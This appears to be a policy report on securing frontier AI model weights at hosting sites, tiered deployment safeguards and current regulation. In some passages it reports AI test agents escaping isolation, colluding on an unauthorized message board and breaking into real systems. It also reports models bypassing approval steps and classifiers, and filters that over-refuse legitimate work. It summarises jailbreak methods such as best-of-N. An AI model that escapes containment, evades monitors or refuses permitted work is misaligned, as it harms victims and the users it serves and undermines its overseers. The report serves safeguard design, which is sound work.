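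A cage suits Site B because the developer already owns the racks there. A cage is harder to use at Site C, where the cloud company may move work between thousands of servers to keep them busy. Reserving one group of servers for the model would cost more and leave less spare capacity when demand rises. The cloud company may also refuse to let a competitor's staff near its equipment, in which case both sides could use an independent guard company.

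### What each level could rest on

The table below shows how a graded standard could combine these protections. Each SL covers theft by the attackers it names, so the table adds the host to the threats at each level.

| Level | Against the host's staff acting alone | Against the host's management |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The host's background checks and access logs | Law and reputation |
| 3 | Keys held by the developer, with attestation before release | Law, reputation and separate staff |
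| 4 | Everything at Level 3, plus a cage and escorts under the developer's control | The same controls, with logs and alarms that the host can't switch off |
| 5 | No unsupervised access to the building or machines | The developer runs the site, and the host only owns it |

At Levels 1 and 2, a theft wouldn't do enough harm to justify much more protection. Level 3 is meant to protect against insiders, so it has to cover the host's staff, since a technician can do the same damage whichever company employs them. Trusting the host's management at this level is a risk, but a reasonable one when the host would gain little by stealing the model and could lose a lot. If the host sells a competing model, the developer should consider adding the cage early.

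No one can justify trusting the host's staff at Level 4, however honest the management is. An intelligence agency that wants the weights can bribe, threaten or plant a technician, and it will choose whichever company makes that easiest. In some countries, it might also order the host to cooperate. Confidential computing alone isn't enough, because researchers have defeated it with equipment that almost any agency could afford. Combining it with a guarded cage would force a thief to get past both the guards and the encryption.

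At Level 5, an attacker with a billion dollars and years to prepare could probably find a new flaw in the chips. Confidential computing is still worth using as an extra layer, but the site should be secure without it.

Sites B and C must both meet Level 4. Site B can do so with a proper cage, escorts for the landlord's workers, and encrypted weights whose keys the developer holds. The landlord has no login to the servers, so its staff would have to break into the cage or tamper with the equipment to steal the model.

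Site C doesn't meet Level 4 today. Its vulnerability rating of 2 covered only outside attackers, and the cloud company can read the weights at any time. Even if the company agrees to use attestation and lets the developer keep the keys, its technicians can still open the servers. The developer should withhold future versions of its strongest model until the cloud company has set aside a caged group of servers. It should also ask the company to delete the copy it already has. In the meantime, the developer could send Site C a smaller, less dangerous model.

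## Tiers of safeguards for deployed models

Suppose the cloud company at Site C builds the cage, lets the developer keep the keys and receives the invented model. The company's technicians can no longer easily steal the weights. But a customer with an ordinary account could still ask the model to break into a hospital's network, and the model might also do so on its own while carrying out a harmless task. SL4 deals only with theft, so it covers neither danger.

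A standard can sort the uses of deployed models into deployment tiers, each with its own required safeguards. The tier depends on what the model can do, who may use it, and how freely it can act on other systems. All copies of a model need the same security level, but one model can be in several deployment tiers at once because different people use it in different ways.

### Four tiers

The following scale is a synthesis of what developers do now and what went wrong in 2026. No regulator has adopted it.

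| Tier | What the model can do | Who may use it | How freely it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing graded High or Extreme | Anyone | In the user's own files and accounts |
| 2 | High, but filters block the dangerous uses | Anyone with a checked account | On the web and with common tools, within default limits |
| 3 | High, with some filters lifted | Approved organizations, for a stated purpose | On systems that the organization owns or has permission to test |
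| 4 | High or Extreme, with filters off or untested | Named staff of the developer and approved testers | Unattended for long periods, or as many copies at once |

To choose a tier, the developer starts with the model's consequence grade. A Low or Moderate model goes in Tier 1, or in Tier 2 if it can act on systems that its user doesn't control. A High model goes in Tier 2 once its filters have passed outside tests. If the developer lifts some filters for one customer, that customer's access moves to Tier 3. An Extreme model stays in Tier 4 until its filters have passed the same tests. After that, only approved organizations may use it.

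Freedom to act matters because a model with a command line and a network connection can exploit a flaw that a model limited to answering questions could only explain how to exploit. It can also quickly repeat the attack on many other companies.

| Safeguard | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Email address | Payment details, and a search for linked accounts | Verified organization and named users | Approval of each person for each project |
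| Real-time filters | The model's own training to refuse | Separate filters on requests and answers | Filters lifted only for the stated purpose | May be off |
| Later monitoring | Spot checks | Automated search across requests and accounts | The same, plus a comparison with the stated purpose | Live monitoring of every action |
| Log retention | Developer's choice | 30 days | 90 days | One year after the project ends |
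| Tools and network | User's own tools | Approval before risky actions | A list of permitted targets | No outside connection except to listed addresses |
| Incident response | Within a week | Within a day | Within an hour, with a contact at the customer | Within minutes, by someone on duty |
| Power to suspend | Close an account | Close an account, or withdraw the model everywhere | The same, or restore the filters for one customer | Automatic stop, and a person outside the project who can stop it |

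The 30 days for Tier 2 match Anthropic's current rule, but the other periods and deadlines are suggestions. Tier 4 must let testers turn the filters off, since otherwise they couldn't find out what the model can do. Restrictions on the environment the model runs in must then provide the protection that the filters otherwise would. An employee who uses the public version with its filters on is in Tier 2, like any other user.

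### How the layers work together

Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in four layers. They originally covered only biological weapons.

The innermost layer is a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous information in real time. To train them, Anthropic wrote rules that classed uses as forbidden, clearly allowed, or allowed but close to forbidden. It then generated synthetic examples of each.

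A slower layer of monitors checks stored conversations. These monitors can use more computing power than the real-time classifiers, so they make fewer mistakes, but they can't stop an answer the user has already read. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and hires companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

When somebody finds a jailbreak, the rapid-response layer uses a model to write many variations of the attack. Anthropic then retrains a classifier on these variations to block them, within days or weeks depending on the danger. In the last layer, Anthropic can exempt an organization from certain filters if it has proved its legitimacy, its basic security and a history of following the rules. Anthropic keeps monitoring the organization and can turn the filters back on.

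This design suits weapons that take a long time to make. The experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would mainly help through repeated conversations over a long period, so catching a user in the tenth conversation could still prevent the attack. Anthropic therefore wasn't trying to withhold single facts such as the formula for sarin. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where one working exploit can do damage the same day.

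Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has broader filters that cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. If a filter detects one of these subjects, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic says it tells the user when this happens.

Besides the restrictions it disclosed, Anthropic covertly limited Claude Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). It dropped the policy a day after the release, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers can't appeal a restriction they don't know about, so a standard should require notice.

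### One model at two levels

In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is only for approved users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two qualifying programs, one for defensive security work and one for professional research in the life sciences. Each program lifts the filters only for its own field. Anthropic did the same in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

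On the synthetic scale, Fable 5.1 is in Tier 2 and Mythos 5.1 is in Tier 3. Both need the same protection against theft, because Fable's filters are separate from its weights, and someone who steals those weights also has Mythos.

OpenAI made a similar split that month with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its Critical level for cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities, and OpenAI plans to extend access with looser safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

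This approach lets a developer give a hospital's security team a stronger tool than it gives the public. But approved organizations attract attackers, because anyone who steals one of their passwords also gets the looser filters. Tier 3 therefore requires named users, a list of permitted targets, and a customer contact who can respond within an hour.

### How often the filters fail

The newest figures come mostly from Anthropic, which has an interest in favorable results. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, and didn't find one. Anthropic acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Another outside tester sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and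 the model complied with none.

For Fable 5.1, two outside organizations and an automated test by the company Gray Swan found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in the cyber filters. These are good signs, but they don't show how often the filters would fail against determined attackers. A search that finds nothing in 1,000 hours might succeed in 5,000, and an attacker who finds a method has no reason to report it.

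Even a very good filter can fail against someone who keeps trying. If a filter independently blocks 99 percent of attempts, a person who sends 100 variations of a request has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, but attackers do use this method, called best-of-N jailbreaking. A monitor that searches stored requests can detect the repeated variations that a filter misses when it checks each request separately, and the developer can then close the account.

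Filters also stop legitimate work. At its launch, Fable 5 handed over to the older model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, by Anthropic's count. If a service had a million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious, a filter that interrupted 5 percent of sessions would interrupt 50,000. Even if it caught 99 of the malicious sessions, the other 49,901 it interrupted would be harmless.

The average also hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that several organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, it did so 100 percent of the time. A programmer doing that kind of work may hardly get to use the model, while a novelist may never notice the filters.

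Anthropic has since narrowed them. It rewrote the biology filter's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, described the harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. The new version interrupts harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine 85 percent less often. Requests about life sciences research and development still go to an Opus model.

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber filters than from Fable 5's. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that now allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The 60 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the filters have become at distinguishing defenders from attackers.

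Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters. On a test of command-line programming, Mythos scored 60.9 percent and Fable scored 55.8 percent. The stricter filters probably account for most of the 5.1-percentage-point difference. TechSpot cautions that these are Anthropic's own results.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government's power to suspend a model can be blunt. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used its export control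 powers.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed no special ability. It says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

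If those tests were fair, the suspension prevented little harm. But the government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail, so the public record mostly gives Anthropic's side.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, and the cloud companies were to follow as soon as possible.

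An order that divides users by nationality, country or profession works only if somebody has already recorded these facts. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's commentary, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It adds that checking people who log in directly isn't enough. A foreign employee can use the model without an account if a company has built it into an internal tool or a product. Recording every user's passport would be excessive for Tier 2, but a Tier 3 customer could keep a list of the people who use each connection.

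A standard should also limit when anyone has to suspend a model. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores four things:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people can find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique from Amazon would score very low on the first. Outside testers would have to check the result, because the companies that want to avoid a suspension shouldn't do the scoring alone.

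### Who does what when a host resells the model

If the filters work, resale at Site C belongs in Tier 2.

| Job | Who does it by default | What the contract should add |
|---|---|---|
| Run the filters | Cloud company | The developer supplies and updates them |
| Search the logs | Cloud company | It sends the developer new attack patterns within a day |
| Know the customers | Cloud company | It applies the developer's identity checks and exchanges lists of banned users |
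| Cut off one customer | Cloud company | It acts within an hour of the developer's request |
| Withdraw the model | Cloud company | The developer can do it too |

The developer can use attestation to make sure that the filters run by building them into the approved program, so that a server without them won't get the key to the weights. To withdraw the model from servers that are already running, the developer needs either a shutdown command that works in the approved program or the cloud company's cooperation.

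Cooperation between sellers matters because an attacker can split requests among them. Suppose an attacker sends 300 variations of a dangerous request, 100 each through the developer and two cloud companies. If each company investigates after 150 suspicious requests, none of them will investigate, although the total is twice the threshold. The companies could detect the pattern by sharing fingerprints of flagged requests and of the payment cards behind them, without sharing anyone's conversations.

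Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that need extra safeguards, including all the Fable and Mythos versions. Anthropic's policies for these models apply on its own services and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The main policy requires that requests and answers be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by citing attacks that show up only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking and state-sponsored espionage.

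That rule upset customers who had chosen a cloud company partly for privacy. On Bedrock, the service Amazon's cloud business AWS uses to resell models, requests to earlier Claude models had never left AWS. The only setting allowed for Fable 5 sent requests to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The security firm Securosis complained that AWS had turned from a neutral broker into a "passthrough".

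AWS now describes that setting as a legacy mode. AWS also offers a mode in which its own staff do any human review and the model's developer doesn't see the content. This is better for privacy, but the developer then depends on AWS to notice a new kind of attack. Developers also ask for different amounts of data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS stores all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. Keeping only flagged traffic exposes fewer conversations, but nobody can later search for an attack that the classifier missed.

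### When the customer won't allow logs

Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist on zero data retention, under which the developer and host delete each request as soon as they have answered it. Real-time filters still work, but the developer and host can't search past requests for misuse, so a bank may never learn that a thief with a stolen password has been using the model through its account.

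Anthropic first refused to sell Fable 5 on these terms. It then gave eligible customers a temporary exemption while it prepared a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan in which the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems would search the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff would investigate.

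| Arrangement | Who stores the logs | Who searches them | Who reads flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock at Fable 5's launch | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| AWS's own review mode | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Anthropic's automated systems | Customer |
| Temporary exemption | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Customer-held logs work well when an outsider has taken over an honest customer's account, because the customer wants to catch the intruder. They work badly when the customer is the attacker, such as a shell company that buys access to hack others, because the company would be warned that its attack had been noticed and could change its method.

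Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 companies and planned to introduce it in stages from the fall of 2026. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack. Neither company's system has a long record yet, so a standard shouldn't assume that customers will act on the warnings.

For Tier 2, a standard could accept customer-held logs from organizations whose identity the seller has verified. The developer should still learn the number and type of warnings each customer received and whether anyone answered them, even if it never sees the conversations. If a customer deletes logs early or ignores a serious warning, the seller should cut off that customer's access. For Tier 3, where some filters are off, the standard shouldn't allow zero retention.

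Longer chains of contracts make this harder. Anthropic lets some companies that build products on Claude offer zero data retention to their own business customers. At Site C, a user might then be three contracts away from the developer. Each seller in the chain should have to pass on the same duties and be able to identify the next buyer, just as a host has to bind its subcontractors.

Retained logs are themselves a risk because they contain trade secrets, medical questions and unpublished code. Anthropic says none of its staff can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and an access log they can't alter records each time they do. These are sensible protections against curious employees, but a hacker could still steal the conversations or a court could demand them.

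### Tests and internal use

None of these customer safeguards would have prevented the worst known incidents of 2026, because no customers were involved.

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

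Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI didn't establish until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents happened during misconfigured tests going back to April, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later paused outside cyber tests.

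The barriers around the tests failed, as did the monitoring that should have caught this. The agents could reach real systems that testers had meant to keep off limits. At OpenAI, they could also reach one another, so a route that one agent found was available to hundreds. The victim knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

Small gaps in a test environment become more dangerous as more agents run in it. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of finding a way out. One agent running for a day has about a 0.24 percent chance. If 1,000 agents run for a day, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 91 percent. A tester who tests the barrier with only one agent would probably see nothing wrong.

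Tier 4 therefore puts the limits outside the model. A test environment should have no route to the internet unless a project needs one, and then only to listed addresses. Before the test starts, someone other than its designer should try to get out of the environment. Monitoring software should stop the run when an agent contacts an unlisted address, without waiting for a person to read the alert.

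Better model behavior would help, but it can't replace those limits. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to reach outside resources when given an impossible task, but that it can still sometimes bypass approval steps and the classifiers that check its actions. Anthropic's tests also covered impossible tasks and groups of agents less well than the company wanted, and a large cyber evaluation may include both.

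An outside company that runs such a test on its own machines is a host like any other, and it is connected to the most dangerous version of the model, often with the filters off. The developer should inspect the company's test environment first and be able to cut the connection at any time. The contract should also specify who warns any victims, because the warning can come days late if the developer and the tester each expect the other to give it.

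The same rules should apply to government testers. Anthropic has promised the US government expanded early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the evaluators. This should produce more independent results than a company's own tests, but it also increases the number of sites where people use an unreleased model.

### Defenders, small companies and open weights

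Cyber filters can hinder defenders more than attackers. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its network, asks for much the same help as a criminal. Fable 5.1 passes requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to a weaker Opus model. An honest tester accepts that model, while a criminal may look for a jailbreak or use another developer's model.

Approved access solves this only for those who can get it. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, so a hospital in Nairobi could not apply on the same terms as one in Boston. Small companies also have trouble with the paperwork. A two-person security firm might give up if verification costs $5,000 in staff time, which a bank could easily afford.

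A standard could let cloud companies or professional associations verify a small firm once and have every developer accept the result. It could also set a deadline for approval decisions. While it waits, the firm could use the strongest model that doesn't need approval, as Anthropic's customers do when the filters pass their requests to Opus. These measures would reduce the burden but not remove it, because any check that keeps criminals out will also delay some honest people.

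Open weights are a more fundamental problem because once anyone can download a model, its developer can't check identities, keep logs or withdraw it, and users can remove its training to refuse. Anthropic noted in 2025 that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights to pass the jailbreak tests in its ASL-3 standard. A cloud company that hosts an open model can still run filters and check who its customers are, but customers can avoid these controls by running the model on their own machines.

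Open models also have advantages. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone else, and a company that relied on one in June 2026 didn't have to worry that a government order would switch it off the same day. A standard that banned all open models would remove these advantages to prevent harms that most of those models can't cause.

A more reasonable rule would base the tier on what an attacker could do with the model after removing its refusals and attaching good tools. If the model would still be in Tier 1, the developer could publish the weights. If it could break into ordinary companies or help novices make weapons, the developer would have to keep it behind filters, unless independent testers found that an existing open model was already as good at those tasks. The developer has to run these tests before publication because it can't move a downloaded copy to a higher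 tier.

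## What is required now, and how compliance is shown

The safeguards described so far are voluntary at Sites A, B and C unless a law or contract requires them. As of early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each had no graded minimum security standard in force for the sites that hold frontier models. The closest thing to one is a US law that requires the Pentagon to write such a standard.

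| Rule | Who has to follow it | Graded? | Does it reach hosts? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the 2026 US defense act | The Pentagon's AI contractors | Yes | Yes, if the host has an agreement with the Pentagon | Framework apparently unpublished |
| Section 1512 of the same act | The Pentagon itself | No | No | Policy was due in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Partly | Only through the developer | Enforceable since August 2026 |
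| UK code of practice | Organizations that choose to | No | Partly | Voluntary |
| California's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies | No published levels | Only hosts that signed | Voluntary |

### The Pentagon's unfinished framework

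Congress enacted the 2026 defense act in December 2025. Section 1513, available in the public archive AGORA as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the digital and physical security of the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework must grade protection by consequence, in proportion to the risk to national security or foreign policy if somebody stole or tampered with the system. It must also take threat into account by giving priority to the systems that interest the most capable attackers. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's category for systems used in intelligence and military command. Congress left the number of levels to the department.

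The framework would apply to any company whose agreement with the Pentagon involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting AI. If the Pentagon buys the invented model from the cloud company at Site C, the cloud company is covered as the host. The landlord at Site B has no agreement with the Pentagon and isn't covered directly. *AI Framework for CMMC*, a page by the consultancy Elevate Consult, says that subcontractors will have the same obligations as contractors, but the definition in section 1513 doesn't mention subcontractors. The Pentagon would have to add them when it writes the framework into its procurement rules.

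The department also has to decide which copies of a model the requirements cover. Section 1513 applies to a system that the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components", including the weights. On a broad reading, the developer would have to protect the same weights at Sites A and B, even if military staff used only Site C. This reading would protect much better against theft than a narrow one, under which the Pentagon could secure its own copy while a thief took an identical one from the leased hall.

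Congress set no deadline for the framework but asked for a status update by June 16, 2026. It also told the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawback of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to favor speed. They cite a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and they urge Congress to check that the department takes the risks seriously.

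*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for its own use of AI. The policy must set standards for testing and auditing and cover threats such as tampering, jailbreaks and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by collecting its answers. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by August 31 on its current practices and their gaps.

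By early December, the Pentagon had apparently not published the framework, the policy, or the report. It had to send the update and the report only to congressional committees, so it may have delivered them privately. A developer negotiating a lease still can't look up what the framework will require.

Two other sections of the act deal with closely related subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states. The guidance would not be binding, though a contract could refer to it. Section 1533 gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a method for assessing AI models, and the department until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues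 point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A powerful model used by a team of 20 could therefore go unassessed, much as a small but dangerous laboratory gets a low score under the federal building standard.

### Certification without outside assessors

Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI framework, as far as feasible, on its existing security rules, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC sorts defense contractors into three levels by the sensitivity of the information they handle.

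| CMMC level | Information | Original check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic details of a contract | Self-assessment |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified material, such as technical drawings | Self-assessment or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified programs | Government assessors |

The department began with self-assessments in November 2025 and planned to require outside assessments more widely from November 10, 2026, but suspended that step on July 13. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that small suppliers had complained of long waits for auditors and costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that some were considering leaving defense work. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a shortage of assessors. On September 3, the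 department ordered its contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from both new and existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* stresses that the security requirements remain. A contractor at Level 2 still has to follow the 110 requirements in NIST's SP 800-171 and score its own compliance. If the score is false, the government can sue under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that obtain federal money dishonestly. That gives an honest executive a reason to check the score, but the government can sue only if it finds out that the score is wrong.

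The Pentagon cited estimates that small businesses spend $593,800 per certification when they need an outside assessor and about $388,600 when they can assess themselves. If the two groups are otherwise similar, removing the assessor saves about a third of the cost. Most of the expense comes from meeting the requirements and documenting compliance, so dropping the audit would not make a serious standard cheap for a developer.

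A frontier AI developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts can afford a $600,000 assessment for every site. The shortage of assessors is a bigger problem than the price, because few people know how to inspect both a building secured like a classified facility and a training cluster. If the Pentagon adds AI to CMMC before it restores outside checks, contractors will mostly assess their own compliance with the graded standard.

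### What the 2027 defense act may add

Congress had not agreed on a defense act for 2027 by November 17, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected lawmakers to settle the act at the same time as defense spending, as Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, published in May, would create a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. It would also speed up security approval for AI on the department's own platforms. The two measures conflict because faster approval leaves less time to find the flaws that the program would report.

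A bipartisan Senate bill from October would require reports from large AI contractors and offer them voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A Senate bill on frontier AI contractors (GovInfo) counts the theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, as an incident. It covers companies that develop or provide a frontier model to the Department of Defense. A cloud company that resells the model would probably be covered, but a landlord that only houses the server racks would not.

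### European and British codes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. If a developer leases space in a Texas data center, the European Commission can hold the developer responsible for the building's physical security, but it has no direct claim on the landlord.

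Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. It then chooses measures to meet that goal, which should get stronger as its models become more capable. This resembles RAND's scale, but without numbered levels. Since each developer writes its own goal, two companies with equally dangerous models could aim to stop different attackers. The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model is openly downloadable. This exemption follows the added-harm argument but doesn't account for sabotage.

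The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on August 2, 2026, and it sent requests for information that month. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and impose fines. Documents can reveal that a developer never set a security goal, but they are poor evidence that server cages stay locked.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets 13 principles for all kinds of AI systems, with no graded levels. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the whole code is voluntary. Developers "shall" give confidential weights "proportionate protections", but the code has no scale for judging what is proportionate. It only recommends using independent security testers.

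The British code places duties on a company that deploys an AI model on its own infrastructure, which it calls a "system operator", but none on a landlord. The cloud company at Site C is probably a system operator. A developer that rents cloud servers "should" make sure that its contract supports the code's requirements, so what the landlord agrees to depends on which side has more bargaining power.

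### State laws, the accord and export conditions

California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. They must follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. California doesn't set a security level or require an outside audit, so a developer faces less legal risk if it publishes a modest plan and follows it than if it publishes an ambitious one and falls short. A largely similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

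Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on self-policing on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although all three host frontier models. An auditor hired under the accord could check what Anthropic does but would need Amazon's permission to inspect an Amazon data center.

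Export controls give the US government more direct power over hosts, because a foreign data center needs the government's permission to import advanced American chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a program that let these data centers apply for standing approval. Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security and accept visits from US officials. A broader rule from January 2025 would have added detailed security conditions, but the department announced in May that it was rescinding the rule.

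The same leverage could work domestically. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. This condition would apply to whoever buys the chips, including a host. It would give the government little leverage over a landlord that buys no chips, or over a company that has already received its chips.

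### Five ways to show compliance

A company can support its claim to meet a standard in several ways, and some establish much more than others.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Who is responsible for the claim | That the claim is true |
| Outside audit | That the evidence and machines the auditor examined met the rules at the time | The state of everything else, or of the site next month |
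| Accreditation | That an authority reviewed the evidence and accepted the remaining risk | That the authority judged well |
| Attack exercise | That a particular team could or couldn't get in | That a better team would fail |
| Continuous technical proof | That the monitored parts are in the approved state now | Anything the sensors and software don't cover |

The reliability of an audit depends heavily on how much the auditor inspects. Suppose the cloud company at Site C runs the model on 200 servers, and four of them have an unapproved management program. An auditor who picks ten servers at random has an 81 percent chance of missing all four. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to inspect 105. Software can check all 200, but somebody then has to check that the list of servers is complete.

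Accreditation adds a decision to the audit. If the auditor reports that four servers don't meet the standard, for example, the accrediting authority decides whether the site may keep the model weights while the cloud company fixes the servers. The authority needs some independence from both the developer and the host, since either may lose a lot of money if approval is refused. It should also set an expiry date for each approval, because a new link to another campus or a new owner can invalidate the reasoning behind it.

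Attack exercises come closer to measuring the protection that a security level is meant to provide, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence of it. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Testers would need 29 failures in a row to conclude that it is below 10 percent. Real attempts also aren't independent, since a team usually learns something from a failure. A successful attack is much more informative because it shows exactly what to repair.

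Attestation is the main form of continuous technical proof, and live feeds from alarms and door locks are another. Belfield also describes a proposal for detecting secret training runs, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing, which would suit a host with several tenants who keep their work secret. But the challenge can't detect somebody copying finished weights from an idle server.

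Each of these methods covers weaknesses in the others. At Level 2, a self-declaration with occasional audits may be enough. At Level 4, a host should have to provide continuous proof for its servers, pass an outside audit of its physical access controls and staff vetting, and withstand repeated attack exercises before an independent authority accredits the site. A declaration is still useful there because the executive who signs it can't later deny responsibility for security.

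### Who may inspect a shared host

None of the rules described above clearly lets an inspector enter a privately owned data center that serves several developers. The Commission can obtain documents and access to the model, but the AI Act doesn't give it a general power to search a landlord's building. Section 1513 requires monitoring and incident reporting without specifying who inspects. In practice, a developer has the inspection rights in its contract, and these don't extend to other tenants' racks.

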